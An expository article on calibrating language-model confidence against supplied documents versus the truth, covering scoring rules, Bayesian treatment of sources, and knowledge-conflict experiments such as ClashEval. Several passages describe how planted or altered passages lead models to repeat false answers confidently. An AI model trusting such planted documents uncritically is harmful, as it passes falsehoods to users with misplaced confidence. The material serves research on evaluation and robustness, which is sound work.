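# Calibration relative to context and calibration relative to the world in language models

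## Two questions that one confidence number can answer

A language model can give a confidence number with its answer, which people and other programs read as the probability that the answer is correct. The model is calibrated if these numbers match the results. If a calibrated model gives 70% confidence to a thousand answers, about seven hundred of them are correct. When the model has a document to work from, "correct" can mean either that the answer agrees with the document or that it is true. Usually both hold, so it doesn't matter which one the number refers to. But when the document is wrong, the same number can be close to the probability that the answer agrees with the document and far from the probability that it is true, or the reverse.

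Suppose a user asks a model when the Suez Canal opened, and the model correctly answers 1869. The user then pastes in a page from a travel guide that gives the opening year as 1859, when digging began, and asks again. The model now answers 1859 with 95% confidence.

An answer of 95% is good if the question is "Does this match the document?", because the guide prints 1859 and five points is a sensible allowance for misreading. It is close to the worst possible answer to "Is this true?", since the printed date is false. A single answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated, so suppose the model answers a hundred such questions, each with a page that gives a false date, and states 95% confidence every time. If ninety-five answers repeat the date on the page, the model's confidence matches the pages exactly. But those ninety-five answers are false, so at most five of the hundred can be true,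 and the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by at least ninety percentage points.

Experiments have found milder versions of this. *NOVA* (2026) describes a test in which two small open models received a correct passage, either alone or alongside two false ones. When the false passages were added, the models' stated confidence stayed about the same, but it matched the correctness of their answers much less closely.

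### Context, memory and retrieval

A model's context is everything it receives before it answers: the question, any instructions or documents, search results, and the conversation so far. Its parametric knowledge, or memory, is what it can answer without any documents. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numerical weights learned in training. In the Suez case, the memory gives 1869 and the context gives 1859. Researchers call such a clash a knowledge conflict.

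In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search program finds passages that seem relevant to the question and pastes them into the context before the model answers. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) built a typical system for *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. For each question that called for a long answer, it took three passages from a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia. Retrieval can supply facts that the model's weights lack, but it can also supply errors, outdated figures and irrelevant pages. Adding a document makes "correct" ambiguous for a factual answer, because the word can then mean agreeing with the document as well as agreeing with the facts.

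### Where the number comes from

The simplest source of a confidence number is the probability a model computes for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If a date takes three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98, the product is about 0.95. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, whatever its quality, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is about 0.98 here. The confidence number therefore depends on which calculation is used.

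Confidence can be measured by agreement among a model's sampled answers, without access to its probabilities. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), Yona, Aharoni and Geva sampled 20 more answers to each question and used a second model to check which ones contradicted the original. They defined confidence as one minus the share that did, so one contradiction in 20 gives 0.95.

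Researchers can also estimate confidence from a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it produces while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the usual form, σ(w·h + b), which takes a weighted sum of the hidden state h, adds a constant b, and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers train the weights on answers already marked right or wrong, so the probe's output depends on what counted as right when the answers were marked.

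The last source is verbalized confidence, which the model states in its own words, either as a number ("95% sure") or as a hedge ("I think"). It is the only kind most users see. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 estimation methods, of which ten use token probabilities, thirteen use consistency among answers and four use the model's words. Sixteen of the 27 need access to the model's internals, which rules them out for most commercial models.

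These readings can disagree sharply. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, probes and sampling agreement in five Qwen2.5 models. Stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with the other two (0.086, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking). It was also unstable when the format changed. In 13,121 of 15,000 replies, the models put their confidence at 90 or more out of 100, but they declined to answer more than a quarter of those questions when a wrong answer lost points. The models have at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more stable. Still, interpreting a calibration result requires knowing where its confidence numbers came from.

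### How to score confidence

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, wrote down the condition for perfect calibration in question answering. For every value p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size.

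Suppose a model gives ten answers. Five carry a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are correct. Five carry 0.6, and three of those are correct. Accuracy in the first group is 0.8, a gap of 0.1. In the second group it is 0.6, and there is no gap. Each group holds half the answers, so

ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

That is good calibration. AUROC measures how well the same numbers separate the three wrong answers from the correct ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven correct and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in eight pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in three, and ten are ties. AUROC is therefore (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

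The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Here it is 0.205. Lower is better, and unlike ECE, the Brier score improves with both better calibration and better sorting. The table gives all three scores for these ten answers and for two other ways a model could have assigned confidence to them.

| Confidence assigned to the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
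|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to five (four correct), 0.6 to five (three correct) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 to all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 to the seven correct, 0.2 to the three wrong | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The second row is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. The third row is preferable, even though it has the worst ECE.

The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, resolution is the spread of the groups' accuracies around the overall accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on the share of correct answers. For the first row of the table, the score is 0.005 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.205. Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, on 842 questions for which they had all three signals. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070), so it looked better calibrated.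 But it had half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147) because it stayed near the models' average accuracy, much like the second row of the table.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) put the usual AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, at 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

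### Two labels and four cases

As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, all these measures take the same two inputs, a confidence score and a judgment of correctness. That judgment can be either of two labels. The context label is 1 if the supplied document supports the answer, and 0 otherwise. This support is also called grounding. The world label is 1 if the answer is true, and 0 otherwise.

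Together the labels give four cases. Here they are for the question about the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869.

| | True (world label 1) | False (world label 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported (context label 1)** | The page gives 1869 and the model answers 1869. | The page gives 1859 and the model answers 1859. |
| **Unsupported (context label 0)** | The page gives 1859 and the model answers 1869 from memory. | The page gives 1869 and the model answers 1896. |

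Accurate documents would eliminate claims that are supported but false, but the two labels would still disagree whenever a model added true details that the documents don't contain. In the long answers that Fadeeva and colleagues collected from a small Llama model, 91% of individual claims were true and only 37% had support in the retrieved passages, so more than half of all claims must have been true without support. That share is partly a result of the prompt, which told the model to draw equally on the passages and on its own knowledge. Even so, they are right to criticise earlier tests that count every unsupported claim as a hallucination (the common word for a model's fabrications), because such tests mark true statements as errors. To get more claims that were supported but false, they had another model rewrite half of the passages behind a set of short-answer questions, adding plausible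 mistakes in dates, people, places and events.

Both labels, truth and support, can be hard to assign. According to one retrieved passage, most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days, and the model claimed that this period was the best time to harvest. AlignScore, an automatic support scorer, gave the claim 0.61, which seems fair because the passage partly implies it. When two people labelled the same hundred claims, they agreed on truth for 87 and on support for 78.

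With two labels there are two kinds of calibration:

- **Calibration relative to context:** among answers with confidence p, the document supports a share p.
- **Calibration relative to the world:** among answers with confidence p, a share p are true.

If "correct" meant "supported" in the example of ten answers, then 0.05 was the ECE relative to context. But two of the four supported answers in the 0.9 group might be false because their source pages contain errors, while the two labels agree for the other eight answers. The model's answers and confidence would be the same as before, but only two of the five most confident answers would be true. The gap in that group would grow to 0.5, and the ECE relative to the world would be 0.25. AUROC would drop to 0.40, below chance, which means that true answers would tend to have lower confidence than false ones.

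AlignScore, a separate program that compares a claim with the passages, shows this kind of split in measured data. Its score is not the answering model's own confidence, but the same arithmetic applies. On the long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.05 against support labels and, for the small Llama model, 0.40 against truth labels. The error is in the opposite direction from the Suez case, because when nine claims in ten are true and fewer than four in ten have support, a score that tracks support is far too low as an estimate of truth.

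### Agreement with the model's internal uncertainty

"Calibration" often also refers to a third property, the agreement between the confidence a model expresses and its internal uncertainty. This property involves neither label. Yona and colleagues defined it in 2024 under the name "faithful response uncertainty". Each assertion in a reply gets a decisiveness score from 0 to 1 for how firmly it is worded, and a confidence score from the 20 samples. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the two scores. On a version of the measure where a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5, the Gemini and GPT models of the time got between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. The best result with a prompt that asked for hedges was 0.70.

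The Suez answer could pass this test perfectly and still be false. If all 20 samples repeat 1859 while the travel guide is in the context, an unhedged "1859" reflects the model's internal state. Yona, Geva and Matias call such confident errors "honest mistakes", and they say explicitly that the target is the internal state, not the external world. That internal state depends on the context as well as on memory, so the samples may well go back to 1869 if the guide is removed.

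A model that attaches "60% sure" to every answer and is right 60% of the time is calibrated relative to the world. But if its sampled answers all agree on some questions and differ on others, its stated confidence does not reflect its internal uncertainty.

So improving one property does not necessarily improve the other. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models and found that methods for aligning confidence with accuracy mostly failed to make hedging more faithful and sometimes made it less so. The two properties also require different training. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to express the uncertainty it already has without changing its beliefs, whereas training for calibration requires someone to mark which answers are correct.

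Human readers may misjudge what a model's hedges mean, so *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) defines each hedge by the model's own usage, as the average sampling confidence of the sentences that contain it. For GPT-5, confidence predicted from the hedge was off by 0.11 on average when the definition came from the same dataset and by 0.26 when it came from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all sat within a narrow band of confidence.

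### No settled name

The literature has no settled name for the distinction between calibration relative to context and calibration relative to the world. The obvious candidate, "faithfulness", already has too many meanings. Fadeeva and colleagues call a claim faithful if it follows from the retrieved text. Yona and colleagues use the word for replies that reflect the model's own uncertainty. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses it in a third sense, for a "Faithfulness Divergence" that it reports alongside a form of ECE.

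Recent attempts to organize the field do not separate what the context supports from what is true. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, sorts miscalibration into four types, and none of the four definitions makes this distinction. The type that covers answers to factual questions compares confidence with "empirical correctness".

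Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, come closer with "evidence-state calibration". They require a model's confidence before it answers to equal its chance of answering correctly from the evidence at hand, and to change by the same amount as that chance when the evidence changes. The second condition is needed because a model could satisfy the first by giving each question its average success rate and ignoring the evidence. But they grade against a reference answer, and their evidence consists of parts of medical cases (real hospital admissions in one dataset, licensing-exam questions in another) or Wikipedia paragraphs padded with unhelpful ones. The evidence can be incomplete or irrelevant, but the design includes nothing like the travel guide, which is relevant but wrong.

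## How the two kinds of calibration are related mathematically

The context label and the world label disagree in only two of the four cases: when the document supports an answer that is false, and when it doesn't support an answer that is true. Any difference between how often the document supports a model's answers and how often those answers are true must come from these two cases.

Take all the answers that a model gives at one level of confidence. The true answers either have support or lack it, and the supported answers are either true or false, so

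share true = share (supported and true) + share (unsupported and true)

share supported = share (supported and true) + share (supported and false).

Subtracting one line from the other removes the term they have in common, which leaves

share true = share supported − share (supported and false) + share (unsupported and true).

For any model and any set of documents, the number of true answers equals the number the documents support, minus the supported answers that are false, plus the unsupported answers that are true. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 0.80. The documents support 80 of them, 12 of those 80 are false, and 5 of the 20 unsupported answers are true. Then 80 − 12 + 5 = 73 answers are true. The confidence equals the share of answers the documents support but exceeds the share of true answers by 0.07.

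The confidence can match both labels only if the share supported and the share true are both 0.80, which requires the last two terms of the identity to be equal. In this example, twelve of the unsupported answers would have to be true instead of five. The two labels would still differ on 24 of the hundred answers, but the shares would be equal because twelve would differ in each direction.

Such cancelling is limited at high confidence. If a model is calibrated relative to context at 0.95, only 5% of the answers it gives with that confidence lack support in the context. Even if all of those are true, they can offset only an equal number of answers that are supported but false. If false documents make more than 5% of the answers false, the model cannot also be calibrated relative to the world at 0.95.

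Fadeeva and colleagues write the same relationship with probabilities, where the bar means "given that it is":

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported).

A confidence number calibrated relative to context gives only P(supported). The other two quantities depend on the documents and the model's memory. For the small Llama model's long answers, the shares given above imply that P(true | unsupported) was at least 0.85, so a lack of support was poor evidence that a claim was false.

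### Documents of different reliability

Suppose a model reports the document's answer correctly 95% of the time, always has a confidence of 0.95, and gives a false answer whenever it misreads the document. The table shows what happens as the documents become less accurate.

| Share of documents that are right | Share of answers supported | Share of answers true | Gap to the context label | Gap to the world label |
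|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.38 |

The model behaves identically in all three rows. The gap between its confidence and the share of true answers is 0.95 times the share of wrong documents, because the model faithfully repeats a document's error in that fraction of cases. Lowering the confidence to close this gap would make the model miscalibrated relative to the context. If 80% of documents are right, a confidence of 0.76 would match the share of true answers but fall 0.19 below the share of answers the documents support.

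The assumption that misreadings produce false answers makes little difference. If every misreading of a wrong document produced the true answer, the share of true answers in the 80% row would rise by 0.05 × 0.20, or one percentage point.

In the top row, an answer is true exactly when the document supports it, so every score is the same whichever label the evaluator uses. A test with only correct documents therefore cannot distinguish the two kinds of calibration. For example, one model might output the probability that it has read the page correctly, and another the probability that the answer is true, allowing for errors in its sources. If both treat every page in the test as correct, both will output 0.95.

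Research on search-based question answering ran into a version of this problem before chatbots were common. Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, studied systems with two parts: a retriever that fetches documents and a reader that takes an answer from them. They wrote the system's confidence in an answer as a sum over the sets of documents that the retriever might return:

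P(answer | question) = Σ P(documents | question) × P(answer | question, documents).

Earlier work had calibrated only the last factor, the reader's confidence, in effect assuming that the retriever is always right. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this shortcut with temperature scaling, which divides a system's raw scores by a fitted number before converting them to probabilities. For a system that writes its own answers, the ECE was 0.55 before calibration, 0.47 after calibrating the reader alone, and 0.04 after calibrating the retriever and reader together.

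Calibrating the reader alone, rather than both parts, increased the error much less when retrieval was better. In a separate task, checking claims against Wikipedia sentences, the retriever succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 77% for question answering. The ECE for that task was 0.014 with only the reader calibrated and 0.012 with both parts calibrated. This fits the pattern in the table, although the retriever's failures were mostly missing or irrelevant passages, not false ones. The size of the question-answering result is also partly due to temperature scaling, a crude method. A more flexible method, based on decision trees, reduced the question-answering ECE to 0.05 with only the reader calibrated.

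### The document as testimony

The right confidence in a particular answer depends on the source's reliability, how plausible the answer was beforehand, and which errors the source tends to make, so it can differ from the source's overall reliability. Bayes' rule combines these factors. It uses the ratio of how often the source would give this answer if it were true to how often it would give it if it were false.

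Take an answer with a prior probability of 0.02, meaning that before seeing the document one would give it a 2% chance of being true. The source is right 90% of the time. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of ten false answers, so it lands on a particular one 1% of the time. After reading the document, the probability that its answer is true is

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) ≈ 0.65.

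Of 10,000 such answers, 200 are true, and the source gives 180 of them. The other 9,800 are false, and the source gives 98 of those by mistake. That makes 278 documents, of which 180 are right. The table repeats the count for a less reliable source, and for one whose errors all give the same false answer because somebody wants readers to believe it.

| Source | Documents that give the answer and are right | Documents that give the answer and are wrong | Probability that the answer is true |
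|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, errors spread over ten answers | 180 | 98 | 0.65 |
| Right 60% of the time, errors spread over ten answers | 120 | 392 | 0.23 |
| Right 90% of the time, errors always this answer | 180 | 980 | 0.16 |

The document could have the same text in all three rows. The sources in the first and last rows are equally reliable overall, but the right confidence in the document is about a quarter as high in the last row as in the first. So the right confidence depends on how the document got into the context as well as on its text.

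Laplace did this calculation in 1820 in *On the Probability of Testimonies*. He considered a witness who reports which numbered ticket was drawn from an urn. If all tickets are equally likely and the witness's errors fall evenly on the other tickets, then a report from a witness who is right nine times in ten has a 0.9 probability of being true, however many tickets there are. But if the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness reports white, the probability that the ball was white is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 999), or about 0.009. This is low because almost all the balls are black, and the witness mistakes a black ball for white one time in ten.

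Laplace warned that some errors may be more likely than others. Some tickets look like the one drawn and are easier to confuse with it, and a lying witness may have a motive for choosing a particular number. Both problems affect documents. The travel guide's 1859 is an easy mistake to make for the year the Suez Canal opened because it is a real date from the canal's history. Someone who plants a false document, like the lying witness, may have a motive for choosing a particular wrong answer.

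He also calculated how much agreement between witnesses raises the probability of an answer. If two independent 90% reliable sources, with evenly spread errors, both give the answer with the 2% prior, its probability rises from 0.65 to about 0.99, because they would rarely make the same mistake by chance. If one source copied the other, the probability stays at 0.65. Five passages supplied by a retrieval system may therefore provide five independent pieces of evidence, or only one if they were all copied from the same source.

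Confidence that follows Bayes' rule is calibrated relative to the world if its assumptions are correct. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, from the documentation of the statistics program Stan, gives the general argument that when the true values come from the assumed process, 90% intervals computed from it contain them 90% of the time. The counts above show the same thing for a single answer, since 180 of the 278 documents, or 65%, are right. But a reader who states 0.65 on the assumption that errors are evenly spread will be overconfident by 0.49 if somebody is pushing this answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models' confidence comes close to these figures, and whether it depends on the source at all.

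### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated relative to the world on average and still be miscalibrated on every kind of document it reads. Suppose half of its documents come from a source that is right 95% of the time and half from one that is right 55% of the time. The model copies every answer correctly and always states a confidence of 0.75. Overall, 75% of its answers are true, so its expected calibration error is zero. Yet it is underconfident by 0.20 on the first source and overconfident by 0.20 on the second.

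If the model stated 0.95 and 0.55 instead, its ECE would still be zero, but its Brier score would improve from 0.1875 to 0.1475. It would also stay calibrated if the mix of documents changed. If the good source supplied 80% of the documents, the share of true answers would rise to 0.87. The constant 0.75 would then be off by 0.12, while the separate numbers would still be correct.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stricter standard for such cases, called multicalibration, out of concern for fairness. A lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying a loan is perfectly calibrated on that group, but it turns away the members who would have repaid. Multicalibration applies to a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. Among the people in each group who received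 the same prediction v, the average true probability must be within a small margin α of v.

The groups must be ones that a predictor could identify in advance. To show why, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who predicts a 0.8 chance of rain on each of ten winter days in one city and a 0.2 chance in another. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that the predicted chance of rain was too high on the sunny days. Her complaint is unreasonable because nobody could have told in advance which days would be sunny.

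A language model can fairly be expected to be calibrated on groups of documents that it can recognise, such as travel guides, unsigned web pages or articles older than the event in question. The more it can tell about its sources, the more groups it can reasonably be expected to be calibrated on. This expectation doesn't extend to false documents as a group, because the only calibrated confidence in an answer that repeats a false document is zero, and a model could state that reliably only if it already knew which documents were false.

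Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can make any existing predictor multicalibrated without making it less accurate, as measured by its average squared distance from the true probabilities. Their method needs examples with known outcomes, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. For documents, the examples must include enough world labels to measure each kind of source.

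### What Dawid's theorem guarantees

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain that he will be calibrated in the long run. This well-known theorem can be mistaken for a proof that he will be. In the paper, a weather forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, each day, knowing the outcome of every earlier forecast. A set of days is then selected by any rule that uses only what he knows when he makes each forecast, such as every day on which he says 30%, or every day that follows rain. Let π be his average forecast on the selected days and p the share of them on which it rains. If he is coherent, he must give probability one to the difference between p and π shrinking to zero as the number of selected days grows without limit.

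So a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated, both overall and within every group he can identify in advance. But the theorem concerns his own expectations and doesn't guarantee that his forecasts will match the weather. In a comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent but will soon be wrong. Oakes (1985) showed that, for any forecasting rule, one can construct a process for which the rule is miscalibrated. In his example, when the forecast is above one half, the actual chance of rain is one minus the forecast, so it rains only 10% of the time when the forecast is 0.9. Weather doesn't react to forecasts in this way, but someone who plants false documents wherever a model is likely to rely on them does something similar.

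The theorem also requires feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed the mathematical results and found that a coherent forecaster who knows all the previous outcomes always expects to be calibrated, while one who doesn't know them expects it only under extra conditions. A language model in ordinary use usually lacks this feedback, because it answers a question from a document and nobody tells it whether the document was right.

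Correcting a forecaster's overall record does not solve the problem either. If it rains on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, one can relabel those forecasts as 20%, but Dawid points out that the corrected forecasts may still be miscalibrated on other selections of days. He gives the example of a forecaster who treats every day as independent and always predicts roughly the share of rainy days so far. If that share stabilizes, his forecasts are calibrated overall. But if rainy days tend to follow one another, it will rain more often than he predicts on days after rain. Similarly, a model recalibrated on a mixture of documents can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be badly overconfident on travel guides.

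### Why next-word training favours the context

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. The training penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, so training rewards a kind of calibration. But these frequencies describe how the text continues, and text that follows a statement usually agrees with it.

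Suppose each document in a training set gives a wrong date near the beginning and mentions the date again later. In 97% of the documents the later mention repeats the error, and in the other 3% it gives the true date. A model that puts 0.97 on the wrong date and 0.03 on the true one has an average log loss of 0.13 nats. A model that puts 0.90 on the true date and 0.10 on the wrong one has an average loss of 2.24. Training pushes towards the first model, whose confidence is close to calibrated about which date the document gives.

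Experiments support the idea that repetition within documents matters. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025) reports experiments that trained language models on artificial text with varying properties. Models learned to use both memory and context well only when three properties occurred together: documents repeated information, they contained a moderate amount of contradictory information, and some facts were much more common than others. Repetition makes it useful for a model to look back at the document. The need for some inconsistency also makes sense, because if documents were always consistent, copying from them would always work and memory would not improve the model's predictions.

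Models therefore favor the context only some of the time. According to the 2026 version of *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, they rely on memory for facts they are confident about and on the context for less familiar ones. The balance also changes during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a test on eight text-classification datasets with reversed labels, where happy reviews, for instance, are labeled negative in the prompt's examples. As training progressed, models frequently switched between following the examples and using the labels' usual meaning. On film reviews, small models consistently used the usual meaning, while large ones often followed the examples.

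A more serious objection is that good prediction requires some ability to recognise unreliable text. A page with one false statement is more likely to contain others, so a model that detects the first can predict the rest better. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles with labels for whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both labelled as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% of pairs against 0.044%). This evidence is indirect, because the labels reflect how an article presents an event. If an article correctly reports that a meeting was cancelled, the meeting is labelled as not having happened, even though the article contains no falsehood.

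They then trained small models on pairs of facts in which both were correct or both were random. Identifying which kind of pair it is reduces the penalty on the second fact. With very many possible answers, the reduction is the binary entropy of the share of correct pairs, which is one bit when half the pairs are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models learned to tell the two kinds apart. They memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches of training examples, but the ability to separate true from false appeared only after about 7,500. It did not appear when every training pair was correct.

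So next-word training can teach a model to recognise false text, but the models used this ability to continue the falsehoods. After a false first fact, they gave the correct answer to the second a lower probability, which improved their predictions on the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. When it completed a sentence about which language someone speaks, the correct answer was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones.

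The argument from next-word training applies most directly to token probabilities in a model with no other training. Commercial models then go through post-training, in which developers reward particular kinds of answer, and this can change how much a model relies on a document. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, compared 31 models, including versions before and after post-training, and found that post-training shifted the balance between memory and context inconsistently across model families.

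Post-training could in principle teach a model to be calibrated relative to the world, but only if it includes some inaccurate documents. If developers reward correct answers and every training document is accurate, a model that repeats the document earns the same reward as one that works out what is true.

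## Which answer wins when the document and the model's memory disagree

Training does not settle which answer a model gives when a document contradicts its memory, so researchers test this directly. The standard experiment has five steps:

1. Ask the model a question without a document, such as when the Suez Canal opened.
2. Record its answer, 1869, as what the model remembers.
3. Take a passage that contains this answer and alter it to support another one, such as 1859.
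4. Put the altered passage in the context and ask again.
5. Count how often the model gives the remembered answer, the passage's answer or something else.

Researchers often summarise the count as a memorization ratio, which is the number of remembered answers divided by the total number of remembered and passage answers. If 20 of 100 replies repeat the remembered answer, 50 give the passage's answer and 30 give something else, the ratio is 20/70, or 0.29. The ratio excludes the other 30 replies, although such replies are usually wrong by both the context label and the world label.

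Only the passage changes between the two questions, so a consistent change in the answers must come from the passage. This holds only if the first answer is stable. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, checked this by giving each model a passage that agreed with its own answer and discarding the questions on which the answer changed anyway. On one set of questions, GPT-4 changed its answer 4% of the time and Vicuna-33B, a smaller model, did so 17% of the time. The experiment cannot measure how often documents mislead models in ordinary use, because the researchers decide how many passages are false.

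Altered passages also differ from real errors. Swapping one name for another leaves details that point to the original name. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a sentence calls London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answers Washington. In another respect, an altered passage is harder to catch than a real error, because the text around the altered fact has no other mistakes to suggest that the passage is unreliable.

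### Stubborn models and credulous ones

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, trained T5 language models to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They then replaced the answer wherever it appeared in the passage, so that in one example the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage, and they compared questions from its training set with new ones. They did not ask the questions without a document.

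A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. It returned to the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a model trained on questions about news did so in up to 75%. Familiar questions made this much more likely. The first model's memorization ratio was 29.5% on its training questions but only 1.5% on questions whose answers had never appeared in training. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50% as model size grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. It was also higher when the passages used in training were often irrelevant, as expected, since such training rewards ignoring the passage.

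Xie and colleagues repeated the word swap on newer chat models and also had ChatGPT write contradicting passages from scratch for the same kind of question. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2 mostly kept their remembered answers when words were swapped, but mostly abandoned them when the passages were newly written. When two newly written passages both contradicted the remembered answer, the memorization ratio was 4% for ChatGPT and 9% for GPT-4. This comparison suggests that clues left by the editing caused much of the earlier tendency to keep remembered answers. It doesn't isolate the effect of coherence, though, because the newly written passages also included arguments for their answers. One passage gave Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited an official government website.

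Adopting a passage's answer was not always a mistake in these tests, because the model's own answer could be wrong. Without documents, GPT-4 gave wrong answers to 49% of the questions in PopQA, a set about people, films and other Wikipedia subjects. Xie and colleagues kept wrong answers in the experiment as long as they were stable.

The models kept their remembered answers more often when the context included a passage supporting each answer. GPT-4's memorization ratio was 65% with one passage for each answer and 75% with two for each. Even with two passages against its remembered answer and one for it, the ratio was 50%. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but preferring the passage that agrees with memory is reasonable if the memory is itself evidence. The effect of passage order is harder to justify. Llama2-7B kept its remembered answer 33% of the time when the supporting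 passage came first and 83% when it came second.

Models keep their remembered answers less often when the documents are real. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) reports that five models readily replaced wrong answers after reading factual documents. They failed more often when the wrong answer also appeared in the text. For example, a model that wrongly gives 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened might keep that answer after reading an accurate history that mentions 1859 as the year digging began. Augenstein's keynote for the information-retrieval conference ECIR, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2025), describes a comparison of artificial conflicts with real web evidence for fact-checking. The artificial data exaggerated how often models reject a document, and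 outright conflicts were rare in the retrieved text.

### Graded errors in ClashEval

A model can get a perfect score on a test that uses only false documents by ignoring every document. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) therefore also includes cases in which the document is right and the model's first answer is wrong. It has 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with an excerpt that contains the answer.

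They then altered the excerpts to varying degrees. They multiplied the correct number by factors from 0.1 to 10 in three of the six subjects, and they moved years by up to a century. They distorted names at three levels, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It switched to 30 mg when given the correct page and to 45 mg when given a page altered to show that dose, but it stayed at 20 mg when the page showed 3, 12 or 300 mg.

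The first three columns of figures below cover conflicts in which only the model's own answer was right, and the last covers those in which only the document was right.

| Model | Kept its own correct answer | Adopted the document's wrong answer | Gave neither | Adopted the document's correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
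| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
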